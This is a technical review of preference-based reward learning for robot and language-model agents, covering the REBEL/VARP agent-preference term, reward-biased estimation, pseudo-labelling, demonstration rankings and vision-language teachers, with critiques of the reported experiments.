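The conclusion does not follow from the policy being the best under the old reward. That fact compares policies under a fixed reward, whereas the added term compares rewards for a fixed policy and does not involve the old reward. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 1 everywhere gives any policy its highest possible return, whatever the old reward was.

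The return that a new reward gives the walker's current behaviour does not determine what the walker would learn from that reward. Suppose the old reward gives a shuffle 1, a stride 2 and a dive 0, and the agent now strides nearly all the time. If a new reward gives a shuffle 3, a stride 2.5 and a dive 5, the return for striding rises from 2 to 2.5. The term therefore favours the new reward over the old one, but an agent trained on it would dive. Another possible reward subtracts 2 from each of the old values, giving −1, 0 and −2. The return for striding falls to 0, so the term counts against this reward, even though it would produce exactly the same behaviour as the old one.

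Two other quantities come closer to the stated aim. The first is the gap between the current policy's return and the best possible return, both under the new reward. It shows whether the current policy is still the best. The penalty in the January 2025 derivation contains this gap until the last step removes half of it. The gap is not a complete safeguard, because it is also zero for a reward that gives every behaviour the same value. The second quantity is the squared difference between the old and new rewards on recent clips, after subtracting the average difference. It measures how close the two rewards are and needs only a saved copy of the old network, but it helps only to the extent that the old reward is worth keeping.

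The 2023 version has a second argument, about a robot that has to reach a very distant goal. Because the robot never gets there, it learns nothing, whereas a goal somewhere in the middle would be easier to learn. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reward should give some priority to what the agent can do. A halfway goal would help, but the term does not create one. If the goal is ten metres away and the robot wanders within two metres of the start, the term raises the reward within those two metres, which makes staying near the start more attractive. At five metres, where the robot never goes, the term adds nothing except through the network's extrapolation.

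### Optimism in adaptive control

An older theory from adaptive control, where a controller has to estimate how a system works while running it, gives a principled reason for adding a return to the objective. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem and the solution that P. R. Kumar, a co-author, proposed with Becker in 1982.

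The natural approach, repeatedly choosing the model under which the observations are most likely and acting as if it were true, can fail with just two slot machines. Machine A pays out 60% of the time and machine B 80%. If the player tries each once and only A pays, the most likely payout rate for B is zero, so the player stays with A forever. The estimate for A converges to 60%, but the estimate for B stays at zero because the player never tries it again.

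If B instead looked better than it was, the player would try it and correct the mistake. The errors that persist are therefore those that make untried options look worse than they are.

Mete and colleagues give the general argument for a system with finitely many states and actions. Let p be the true model, θ the long-run estimate, and π the best policy for θ. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that θ matches p on everything that happens under π, but may differ from p elsewhere. The return of π is therefore the same under both models. Since π is the best policy for θ but may not be the best for p, the best return under θ cannot exceed the best return under p. Maximum likelihood is therefore biased towards models with a low best return.

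Kumar and Becker corrected this with a bias in the other direction. In the additive form, which *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) also gives, the controller chooses the θ that maximises

log-likelihood + α(t) J*(θ),

where J*(θ) is the return of the best policy under θ and t is the number of steps so far. The weight α(t) has to grow without limit, but more slowly than t. The evidence in the log-likelihood grows in proportion to t, so a slower bias never overrules what the controller keeps observing. Because the bias still grows, it eventually outweighs a handful of misleading early observations.

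For the slot machines, suppose the player is already sure of A's 60% payout rate, and let q be the estimated payout rate of B. After one failure on B, the objective is log(1 − q) + α max(0.6, q). Leaving q at zero gives 0.6α. The best optimistic estimate, q = 1 − 1/α, gives α − 1 − log α, which is larger once α exceeds about 7.6. At that point the estimate for B jumps from 0 to 0.87, and the player tries B again. If α(t) is log t, this happens after about 1,900 plays.

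Because of the bias, the best return under the long-run estimate is at least as high as the true best return. The estimate is still accurate for everything that happens under π, so π's true return equals the best return under the estimate. π's true return is therefore at least as high as the true best return, so π is optimal.

Mete and colleagues show that the controller's regret, the total reward it misses while learning compared with the best policy, grows only as log T over T steps. The method re-estimates the model at the start of each episode, and episodes double in length. In their simulations it outperformed two established exploration methods, UCRL2 and Thompson sampling. The regret bound contains the fifth power of the number of states, so it is of little practical use for large problems. Setting α also requires knowing the gap between the best and second-best policies. *Exploration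 Through Reward Biasing* (2019) had already found this gap important for slot-machine problems and showed how to estimate it during learning. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) applies the same principle to discounted returns.

The 2023 objective in *REBEL* looks much like this one, with λ in place of α. The important difference is that it adds V, the return of the current policy, while this one adds J*(θ), the return of the best policy under the candidate model, which the agent may never have tried. In the slot-machine example, the current policy plays A, so adding V raises the estimate for A but not for B, and the player favours A more strongly than before.

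Using the best policy's return in the formula doesn't remove the difficulty if the reward model learns by gradient descent. By the envelope theorem, the two returns have the same slope when the current policy is the best one. At q = 0 that slope is zero for B, because the best policy never plays it. Small steps don't reach the optimistic estimate of 0.87, because they would have to cross a region where the objective is lower. A policy with an entropy bonus plays B some of the time, which gives the term a small slope there, but the term still mostly affects the reward for whatever the agent does most.

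### Optimism and pessimism with preference labels

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, bring this idea to preference labels and give a use for both signs. They train language models, so behaviour here means a response y to a prompt x. Their reward model minimises

ℓ(r) − sign · α · J*(r).

Here ℓ is the usual preference loss summed over the labels, and J*(r) is the highest achievable value of the return under r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The sign is +1 online, where the current policy keeps generating new pairs for labelling, and −1 offline, where the dataset is fixed.

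In online training, the policy produces an overrated response, a teacher compares it with something better, and its estimated reward falls. But the policy may never produce an underrated response again, so it is safer to err towards optimism. Pessimism is safer in offline training, because nobody will correct an overrated response and training will make the policy favour it. Optimistic and pessimistic methods usually calculate a confidence interval for each reward and use its upper or lower end. Mei and colleagues use J* instead because such intervals are extremely difficult to construct for large neural networks.

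They also have to stop the arbitrary constant, which here can differ from prompt to prompt, from moving J*. They therefore allow only rewards whose average is zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. With this condition, and the formula that *SAIL* uses to read the reward off the policy, the objective becomes the DPO loss plus

sign · αβ E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ], with responses y from π_cal,

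where π₀ is the reference model. With the online sign, minimising this pushes the policy away from the calibration policy. With the offline sign, it pushes the policy towards it.

The effect on a particular behaviour therefore depends on the calibration policy as well as the sign. Suppose there are two behaviours and four labels, three for A and one for B, with β = 1 and a reference model that picks each half the time. Without the added term, the trained policy picks B 25% of the time. The table shows how often it picks B when α = 0.5.

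| Calibration policy | Online sign | Offline sign |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| Always B | 14.3% | 33.3% |

Optimism makes B more common if the calibration policy always does A, and less common if it always does B. The calibration policy should therefore represent familiar behaviour, so that the online sign favours novelty and the offline sign favours what the data already cover. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats calibration as a design choice. For example, an offline method could calibrate on the preferred responses in the dataset, which would make the added term an ordinary loss for imitating them.

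Mei and colleagues prove guarantees for rewards that are linear in known features, with the same rates as standard optimistic and pessimistic methods. They also report improved results on a summarisation task and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions. They interpret several concurrent papers as using other calibration policies. One of these, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Zhihan Liu and others, 2024), studies the offline case. It also subtracts the return, and it bounds the number of samples needed for reward models more general than linear ones.

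None of these guarantees covers a walker whose reward and policy are neural networks. The reasoning about when each error can be corrected still applies, because it depends only on whether new labels will arrive.

### The sign during a PEBBLE run

A PEBBLE run is online until its label budget runs out and offline after that. By the reasoning above, the best policy's return should have a plus sign during the online phase and a minus sign during the offline phase, but *REBEL* and *VARP* give a single sign throughout training.

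The dive example shows the effect of the switch when the reference is the labelled clips, half shuffles and half strides. Their average learned sum is subtracted from the best policy's return, so the term's push on each behaviour is proportional to the agent's share of that behaviour minus the reference share. The table again uses x = 3, where two-thirds of the agent's clips are dives.

| Behaviour | Push with the plus sign | Push with the minus sign | Minus sign without a reference |
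|---|---|---|---|
| Dive | +0.67λ | −0.67λ | −0.67λ |
| Stride | −0.26λ | +0.26λ | −0.24λ |
| Shuffle | −0.41λ | +0.41λ | −0.09λ |

While labels are still arriving, the plus sign makes the agent dive more, so the teacher soon sees dives next to strides. If the loss sums over labels, each label for the stride pushes the dive's reward down with a force of 0.73, so a single label is enough to outweigh a λ of 1. The drawback is some extra diving before the next session. If the unfamiliar behaviour were a good run instead, the plus sign would have brought it to the teacher's attention sooner.

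Once the labels have stopped, the plus sign would raise the dive's reward, with no new labels to counteract it. The minus sign lowers the dive's reward and raises the reward of the two behaviours that the teacher has seen. This pessimism would also lower the reward of a good run that has no labels.

When the term includes a reference, the minus sign lowers the reward for unfamiliar behaviour and raises it for familiar behaviour. Without a reference, as in equation 9 of *REBEL*, the minus sign lowers all three rewards, and it lowers the stride's reward more than the shuffle's.

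The weight should also change over time. The 1982 theory requires a bias that grows, but more slowly than the evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues average the log-likelihood over the labels, so a constant λ is equivalent to a bias that grows in proportion to the number of labels, and its influence never fades. For the bias to grow only as the logarithm of the number of labels, λ would have to fall by 85% between the 100th label and the 1,000th. Singh and colleagues sum over the labels, so a constant λ loses influence as labels accumulate. But the bias then does not grow at all, so it may never be strong enough to overcome a misleading early label.

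## Training pairs that contain the agent's own behaviour

The reward model can change the agent-preference term just by shifting every reward up or down, because the term involves no comparison. Other methods instead pair one of the agent's clips with another clip, label the pair without human input, and train the reward model on it with the usual loss.

Write δ for a reference clip and σ for a clip of the agent. If the label says that the reference is better, the pair adds the loss

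ℓ(δ ≻ σ) = −log P(δ ≻ σ) = log(1 + exp[ R(σ) − R(δ) ]).

As with any preference label, the loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed predicted rewards. Training therefore lowers the sum for the agent's clip relative to the reference clip, and the gradient shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly.

With a minus sign, the agent-preference term has no such anchor and keeps lowering the agent's reward, however low it already is. But the advantage of a pair depends on its label being right, and no person checks the label here.

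### Demonstrations ranked above the agent

The simplest way to get labels is to assume that an expert does better than the agent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses this assumption to train agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. The agent first imitates recordings of an expert player, then plays by itself. The algorithm draws 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's play for an annotator to compare. In most runs the annotator was a scripted teacher. The algorithm also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and labels the expert's clip as better, which adds 1,000 labels without the annotator. The annotator supplies another 6,300 labels during training, but the algorithm makes no more automatic pairs.

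The automatic labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely finds rewards by exploring. In Private Eye, adding ordinary preference labels to imitation greatly lowered scores unless the automatic labels were also included. The automatic labels made no significant difference in most other games, and they lowered scores in Breakout. The expert averaged only 38 points in Breakout and never used the best tactic, which is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. Agents trained on preferences without demonstrations averaged about 100. Each setting had three runs, and Breakout scores varied a lot between them.

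Even a good player's recording has dull stretches, so a random clip from it may be no better than the imitator's clip. In games with rare rewards, a teacher would call many of these pairs a tie, but the automatic label always marks one clip as better. Ibarz and colleagues allow for random answers in the same way as Christiano and colleagues, which limits the loss from any one wrong label to 3.0.

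A demonstration can also serve as a reference without any clips from the agent. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) ranks a person's demonstration above noisy variations of it. This suits a robot arm that someone guides by hand, because the robot doesn't need to learn by trial and error. But for the walker, a reward model trained this way would learn that a clean stride is better than a wobbly one and might learn nothing about dives.

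### LEOPARD: one demonstration against many trajectories

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, keep ranking demonstrations above the agent throughout training. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, has one loss term for each demonstration δ. With their scaling constant set to 1, it is

log( 1 + Σₖ exp[ R(σₖ) − R(δ) ] ),

where the sum runs over the agent's trajectories σₖ and any demonstrations that rank below δ. With a single trajectory, this is the pair loss. With several, it is minus the log-probability of picking δ out of the whole set.

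Suppose the demonstration is a stride with a learned sum of 2, and the agent has produced two dives, each with a sum of 3, and one shuffle with a sum of 1. The table shows the force on each clip's learned sum.

| Clip | Average of three separate pairs | LEOPARD's ranking loss | Agent-preference term, lowering sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated stride | +0.58 | +0.85 | 0 |
| Each dive | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.33λ |
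| Shuffle | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.33λ |

The ranking loss lowers the rating of each dive about seven times as strongly as that of the shuffle, because it puts the most weight on the trajectories that the reward model rates highest. This helps against reward hacking, where the highest-rated behaviour is overrated. The agent-preference term weights all three clips equally.

LEOPARD can also learn from failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the agent's trajectories. This ranking raises the agent's reward relative to the failures, so the same loss can raise or lower the agent's relative reward depending on the reference. The assumed ranking can be wrong here too. In Cliff Walking, a grid game, the agent can easily do as badly as a failed demonstration, so for that game Brown and colleagues ranked the failures only below the good demonstrations.

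The complete objective adds the ordinary pair loss for preference labels and a penalty on abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward model agrees with every ranking in the data. The total is a sum over all the feedback, so contradictory labels can keep it above this threshold. If a teacher ranks the same two clips both ways, those two labels alone contribute at least 1.39.

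### Demonstrations are easy to recognise

Demonstrations and preferences need different amounts of training. At first, the loss on demonstrations is usually much higher, because whole trajectories are longer than clips and each demonstration takes part in many comparisons. But Brown and colleagues observe that this loss is easier to reduce. Demonstrations tend to look very different from anything the agent does, so the network only has to tell the two apart. To fit preference labels, it has to compare the agent's clips with each other, which is harder. Brown and colleagues offer this as a general observation, without separate loss curves for the two kinds of data.

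Training on demonstrations alone would need a few passes at most, but preferences might need more, so LEOPARD does not fix the number of steps. It stops training the reward model when the loss has changed by less than 10% per step for three steps in a row, or after 256 passes over the smallest data source.

A low loss on the demonstrations is weak evidence of a good reward, because a network could give every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every other step −1. This would rank all the demonstrations correctly but would not show which of the agent's attempts was best. That information has to come from preference labels or from how the network generalises.

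Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on two simulated robots and two simpler games, with 16 runs per setting. All the feedback was synthetic, consisting of noisy preference labels and demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. They compared LEOPARD with two baselines. AILP combines adversarial imitation with preferences, while the other baseline infers a reward from demonstrations with DeepIRL and then refines it with preferences. The table gives the final true return, using each baseline's best training setting for each task.

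| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, preferences only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP, half of each | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| DeepIRL, then preferences, half of each | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

LEOPARD clearly beat both baselines when trained on both kinds of feedback. The advantage of mixing feedback is less clear. On Half Cheetah, the mixture scored 630 more than demonstrations alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 680. On Lunar Lander and Ant, demonstrations alone had the higher average. With only demonstrations, DeepIRL averaged 849 on Cliff Walking and LEOPARD averaged 580, but this difference could also be noise.

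Two details weaken the comparison further. These tests use a version of AILP without its initial exploration phase or its method for choosing queries. The Cliff Walking averages also exclude runs with extremely low scores, including two of the 16 LEOPARD runs with mixed feedback.

### When the agent catches up with the demonstrator

Ibarz and colleagues describe their automatic labels as closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning. In that method, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Let D(σ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−R(σ)]) be the discriminator's probability that a clip came from the expert. Its loss on one clip from each source is

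−log D(δ) − log[ 1 − D(σ) ] = log(1 + exp[ −R(δ) ]) + log(1 + exp[ R(σ) ]).

The right-hand side is the sum of two pair losses that use an imaginary clip whose learned rewards always sum to zero. One loss favours the demonstration over the imaginary clip, and the other favours the imaginary clip over the agent's clip. An automatic pair compares the two real clips directly. Both methods label clips by who produced them, which is a good guide to quality only while the expert is better than the agent.

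Suppose the demonstrator strides in 90% of its clips and runs in 10%, and the teacher would prefer a run. While the agent mostly dives, the automatic pairs correctly lower the reward for diving. If the agent later strides and runs in the same proportions as the demonstrator, each behaviour is preferred in the pairs as often as it is rejected. The reward that best fits these pairs is then the same for both behaviours, so it gives the agent no incentive to run more often.

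If the agent improves further, so that it runs in 90% of its clips and strides in 10%, the labels become harmful. In 81% of the pairs a demonstrated stride beats one of the agent's runs, while in 1% a demonstrated run beats one of its strides. The best-fitting reward scores a stride higher than a run by log 81, or about 4.4, although the run is better. A discriminator trained on the same clips would learn the same difference.

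Enough preference labels can correct this. If m automatic pairs rank the stride above the run and k of the teacher's labels rank the run above the stride, the fitted probability that the run wins is k/(k + m). With twice as many automatic pairs as teacher's labels, as in the first batch of the Atari experiments, that probability is only a third.

Ibarz and colleagues largely avoid the problem, because their automatic pairs contain only clips from the initial imitator. The pairs leave out later behaviour that surpasses the expert, but also any faults the agent develops later. LEOPARD keeps adding new trajectories, so it can respond to new faults but can also penalise real improvement. Its experiments are unlikely to reveal this penalty, because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

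In Enduro, the agent surpassed the expert, who averaged 641 points. With the full set of labels, agents scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. The automatic labels are probably not the main cause of the lower score, because the policy also trained on a separate imitation loss. Gradually removing that loss improved the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the demonstrations.

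### The reward model labels its own pairs

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, extended PEBBLE with labels that need neither a demonstrator nor a teacher. Their method draws unlabelled pairs of the agent's clips from the replay buffer, and the reward model predicts which clip the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold κ, training uses the prediction as a pseudo-label. With σ⁺ for the predicted winner and σ⁻ for the loser, the added loss is

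λ ℓ(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) if P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) > κ, and 0 otherwise.

Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and κ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Each training batch has four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, because many unlabelled pairs fall below the threshold. This loss can only widen differences that the reward model already predicts, since neither clip is a trusted reference.

The method also crops each pair to get more training data from it. It takes a random segment from each clip, with the same length for both but different starting points, and keeps the original label. This assumes that the teacher would judge the shorter segments the same way, which can be false if the crop removes the moment that decided the comparison, such as a fall at the end of a clip.

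With 400 labels on the window-opening task, SURF did as well as an agent trained on the hidden reward, while plain PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to do so. SURF matched the hidden-reward agent on four of six Meta-World tasks. On the walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 labels. These results come from five runs per setting with a scripted teacher. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different technique for learning from unlabelled data on Atari and found little improvement and less stable training, so the benefit may not carry over to every domain or technique.

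Summed rewards can easily reach a threshold of 0.99. The totals for the two clips need to differ by only log 99, or about 4.6, which over 50 steps is 0.09 per step on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the reward model has never been trained on a label for a dive and scores dives 0.1 per step above strides. It then predicts with a probability of 0.993 that the dive is preferred, so the pair passes the threshold and training on its pseudo-label makes the error larger. The agent also learns to dive more, which puts more dives into the buffer and so into later pseudo-labels.

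One correct label from the teacher may not stop this. Suppose half of all unlabelled pairs compare a dive with a stride, but only one of the teacher's 1,000 labels does. Park and colleagues average the two losses separately, so the pseudo-labels together have 500 times the weight of that label. The model's probability that the dive wins settles at 500/501, or 0.998, and the error remains. It takes six correct labels to bring the probability below 0.99, at which point the pseudo-labels for these pairs drop out and only the teacher's labels remain.

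The number of correct labels needed rises from 1 to 27 as the threshold κ falls from 0.999 to 0.95. This fits the finding that performance on the walker was similar for thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 but worse at 0.95. The walker result is only indirect evidence of self-reinforcing errors, because a lower threshold also admits more ordinary mistakes. The *SAIL* variants in which a language model labels its own responses run a similar risk.

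### A vision-language model as the teacher

A vision-language model can label the agent's newest behaviour without depending on the reward model's current predictions. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the teacher in the PEBBLE loop with a vision-language model. The loss is again ℓ(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻), but the vision-language model chooses the preferred clip, and each clip is a single image from the agent's training. The user provides only a sentence describing the goal, such as moving a cube as close as possible to a hole.

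The algorithm draws two images at random and queries the model in two stages. In the first, the model describes each image and compares how well the two achieve the goal. In the second, it takes that analysis as input and outputs whether the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. The algorithm discards pairs with no clear difference. When Wang and colleagues asked for a label without the analysis stage, success was lower on three of the four tasks they tried.

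The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth, with five runs each. The method matched or beat labels from the hidden reward on every task except cloth folding. It did better than the hidden reward at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require. Asking the model for a score instead of a comparison worked less well on every task. With scores, the learned reward for the drawer task stayed at zero, probably because the model scored nearly every image zero.

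The labels were more often right than wrong on every task, and they were most accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. Late in training, the agent's recent attempts tend to resemble each other, so the comparisons that would refine its current behaviour are the most likely to be mislabelled. Drawing images from the whole of training keeps some easy pairs in the data, but they mostly show that the agent has improved since the start. The experiments also made the robot invisible in the Meta-World images so that the model would attend to the object. Hiding the robot is easy in a simulator but needs extra image processing in the real world.

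A single final image also does not show how the robot moved, and two attempts may leave the drawer in the same position after very different movements. *VARP* adds a sketch of the movement to the final image. Singh and colleagues record the position of the robot's hand at each step, use the camera's known position and focal length to project the path onto the image, and draw it as a line that darkens from bright yellow over time. They then use the same two-stage query, with GPT-4o as the teacher.

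They report that the sketches improve label accuracy by roughly 15–20% on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The improvement was larger when the two attempts differed more in progress. The sketch follows only the hand, which is enough for these tasks, but it would show little of a walking robot's posture.

An improvement of this size matters for the reward model. If label accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, for example, the share of wrong labels would halve. For a pair of behaviours that the teacher compares many times, the learned difference in reward would rise from log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 to log(0.84/0.16) = 1.66.

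With more accurate labels, λ can also be set higher before the agent-preference term does harm. Suppose the agent always does the worse of two behaviours and the term raises that behaviour's reward. With an averaged label loss, the term removes the learned preference for the better behaviour at λ = 0.18 when the labels are 68% accurate, and at λ = 0.34 when they are 84% accurate. A trial that adds the sketches and the term together therefore cannot show how much the term contributes.

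*VARP* and *RL-VLM-F* use the labels to train a reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences. This leaves no reward model for an agent-preference term to regularise, but the policy still depends on the accuracy of the labels.

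## What the control experiments show

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the agent-preference term in three successive versions of their *REBEL* paper, and Singh and colleagues tested it again in *VARP*. Every test ran in a simulator. Agents trained with the term plausibly did better than PEBBLE under the settings used, but the results do not show that the agent's own trajectories were the reason.

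| Experiment | Tasks | Source of labels | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, December 2023 | Walker | Scripted teacher | Not stated |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, April 2024 | Walker, cheetah, door opening, button pressing, visual control | Scripted teacher | 3 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, January 2025 | Walker, cheetah | Scripted teacher | 3 |
| Singh and colleagues, term alone | Walker, cheetah, three Meta-World tasks | Scripted teacher | Not stated |
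| Singh and colleagues, term and sketches | Three Meta-World tasks | GPT-4o | Not stated |

### A large gain on the walker

In the December 2023 version, PEBBLE's walker reaches a return of about 500 and REBEL's about 900, out of a possible 1,000. PEBBLE with SURF falls in between. A return below 800 is clearly sub-optimal on this benchmark, so the PEBBLE agent did the task badly. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute REBEL's gain to the agent-preference term.

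Their paper describes the rewards for standing, walking and running, but doesn't name the task in the plot and gives the training settings only in supplementary material. PEBBLE's score depends heavily on such details. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple also trained their reward network to represent how states follow from actions. On the walker and the cheetah, they then matched the performance of existing methods with 50 labels instead of 500. A PEBBLE score of 500 may therefore reflect little more than a shortage of labels.

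Chakraborty and colleagues gave their scripted teachers human failings such as randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes, but they do not specify which failings applied to which curve, or how strong they were. In the B-Pref tests, wrong labels alone often made PEBBLE perform poorly, so they could also explain part of the gap between 500 and 1,000.

The abstract also claims up to 70% better sample efficiency, which means reaching a similar return with fewer samples. This figure adds little to the difference in final return, because it depends on the return at which one compares the methods. Suppose both agents approach their final returns at the same rate, following A(1 − e^(−t/T)), with A = 500 for PEBBLE and A = 900 for REBEL.

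| Return to reach | Time for PEBBLE | Time for REBEL | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.69 T | 0.33 T | 53% |
| 450 | 2.30 T | 0.69 T | 70% |
| 495 | 4.61 T | 0.80 T | 83% |

A 70% saving can therefore follow from the higher plateau alone. The wording is also ambiguous, since it could mean 70% fewer samples or 70% more progress per sample, which would reduce the number of samples by only 41%. The samples are presumably simulated steps, but the number of labels usually matters more for a method that learns from people.

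### More tasks, then fewer

The April 2024 version is a real improvement on the earlier one, which had one plot for one body. It adds the cheetah, two Meta-World tasks (opening a door and pressing a button) and visual control. It averages results over three runs and scores every method by the hidden reward.

The latest version, from January 2025, covers just the walker and the cheetah, so it supports the term only on locomotion. Its abstract also no longer contains the 70% figure. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explain either change. Researchers drop results for many reasons, including space, so the omission is not evidence that the manipulation results were wrong.

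The January text gives no final returns. It reports that REBEL did best and came closer to the maximum than PEBBLE, with or without SURF. It describes the environments as visual and high-dimensional but does not specify whether the agents received camera images or the usual short list of numbers. Learning from images alone is much harder, because the agent first has to work out its own posture.

The dotted "oracle" line in these plots marks the highest possible return. The plots have no curve for an agent trained on the hidden reward, so they can't show how much of PEBBLE's shortfall comes from the learned reward.

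### Choosing λ

Chakraborty and colleagues trained REBEL with several values of λ and found that smaller values gave higher returns. They add that λ can't be too small, because at λ = 0 the loss is the same as PEBBLE's. They cite PEBBLE's lower curve in the main comparison as evidence that performance would then drop.

That argument assumes that the REBEL program with λ = 0 is the same as PEBBLE. If the two programs also differ in, for example, network size or the number of reward updates, the comparison includes the effect of those differences. Running the REBEL program with λ = 0 would remove the doubt and would require a few more runs.

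The reported pattern is also unusual. A regulariser's effect normally fades as its weight shrinks, so a very small λ should give nearly the same return as PEBBLE. The exception is when no dive has a label yet. The preference loss then has zero gradient with respect to the dive's learned sum, so even a tiny λ pushes that sum steadily in one direction. With enough training steps, every positive λ gives the same result, which differs from the result at λ = 0. This tie-breaking would fit the pattern, but so would an unreported difference between the programs.

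Tuning λ also biases the comparison in favour of the regularised method. Suppose that λ has no effect, that an experimenter tries five values with three runs each, and that returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100. The best of the five averages will exceed the true mean by an expected 67 points. PEBBLE has no λ to tune, so its average doesn't benefit from this selection. The bias is far too small to explain a gain of 400, but it could account for much of a gain of 100.

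The experimenter also picks the best λ using the true return, which is computed from the hidden reward. Someone training a robot on real preferences has no such reward to use. They could ask people to compare the finished policies, but this takes more labels, and the published comparisons do not count labels used for tuning.

### Labelling more often

In a second ablation, Chakraborty and colleagues varied how often the teacher gives labels. The December text mistakenly gives the interval as 20 episodes for both the low and the high setting. They corrected the high setting to every 10 episodes in April 2024, but a caption gives the two levels as 100 and 50. The caption matches the corrected intervals if its figures are numbers of labelling sessions and each run lasts 1,000 episodes, or a million steps.

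More frequent labelling gave higher returns. If each session contains the same number of labels, halving the interval between sessions doubles the total number of labels, so the higher returns could come from more labels or fresher ones. Varying the interval while keeping the total fixed would separate the two effects.

In the ablation, REBEL's reward model evidently lacked information at the lower setting that more labels could supply, so the regularisation term does not replace labels. A matching pair of PEBBLE runs would show whether the gap between the methods narrows as labels increase, as it did for *Meta-Reward-Net*.

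### The term on its own in *VARP*

Singh and colleagues ran one experiment without the vision-language model. A scripted teacher labels clips by the hidden reward instead, and they compare the results with those of PEBBLE and SURF. The sketches can't affect these labels, so this is the only experiment in *VARP* that isolates the regulariser.

The section on this experiment has no figures for the size of the gain. According to the abstract, the term raised episode returns by 20–30% in locomotion tasks, but there is no corresponding figure for the Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher.

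A gain of 20–30% is much smaller than the 80% of December 2023, although both experiments include the walker and five people worked on both papers. If PEBBLE's return were 500 again, a 20–30% gain would give 600 to 650, well short of 900. The results are compatible if PEBBLE did better the second time. From a baseline of 800, for example, the largest possible gain is 25%. But then PEBBLE's score would have changed between experiments by about as much as the term is supposed to improve it. The difference could also come from the cheetah, λ, or the sign of the term.

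It is also unclear which return the plots show. Singh and colleagues define episode reward as the sum of the learned reward over an episode. As printed, their regularisation term raises the learned reward on the agent's behaviour, so it could raise this sum without improving the behaviour. For example, if the learned reward on the walker rose by 0.1 at every step, the learned return of a 1,000-step episode would rise by 100, a 20% gain from a baseline of 500.

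For the Meta-World tasks, the scale of the plots suggests that the definition is a mistake. The vertical axes extend to 3,000 or 4,000, but a learned return from PEBBLE's reward network could not exceed 500, because an episode has at most 500 steps and the network never outputs more than 1 per step. The benchmark's own graded reward reaches 10 per step in its current version, so a capable agent can collect several thousand. Unless *VARP* uses an unbounded reward network, its Meta-World plots show the true return.

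For locomotion, the scale does not show whether the reported return is the learned or the true one, because both have a maximum of 1,000 for a walker or a cheetah. Singh and colleagues call it "episode return" here and follow the practice of PEBBLE and SURF, which suggests they mean the true return. In the January 2025 version of *REBEL*, Chakraborty and colleagues state explicitly that they measured performance on the ground-truth reward.

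### The term and the sketches together

The main *VARP* experiment uses GPT-4o as the teacher on the three Meta-World tasks and compares the complete method with two others. In one, adapted from *RL-VLM-F*, the vision-language model compares plain final images. In the other, it gives each image a score between 0 and 1.

The complete method succeeded in about 70–80% of attempts, compared with less than 50% for the standard approaches. Episode rewards rose by about 27%. Success is the more convincing measure because it depends on the benchmark's criteria and not on the learned reward. The two figures can differ so much because the graded episode reward also counts partial progress.

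Going from the *RL-VLM-F* baseline to *VARP* changes both the labels and the reward model's loss. Four versions of the method would separate the two effects:

| | Plain images | Images with sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term | *RL-VLM-F* baseline | Not among the reported methods |
| With the term | Not among the reported methods | *VARP* |

The missing versions would also show whether the two changes interact. The term might help more when the labels are poor, since the reward model then has less reliable information to learn from. It might also do more harm, because poor labels do less to correct the reward model if the term biases it in the wrong direction.

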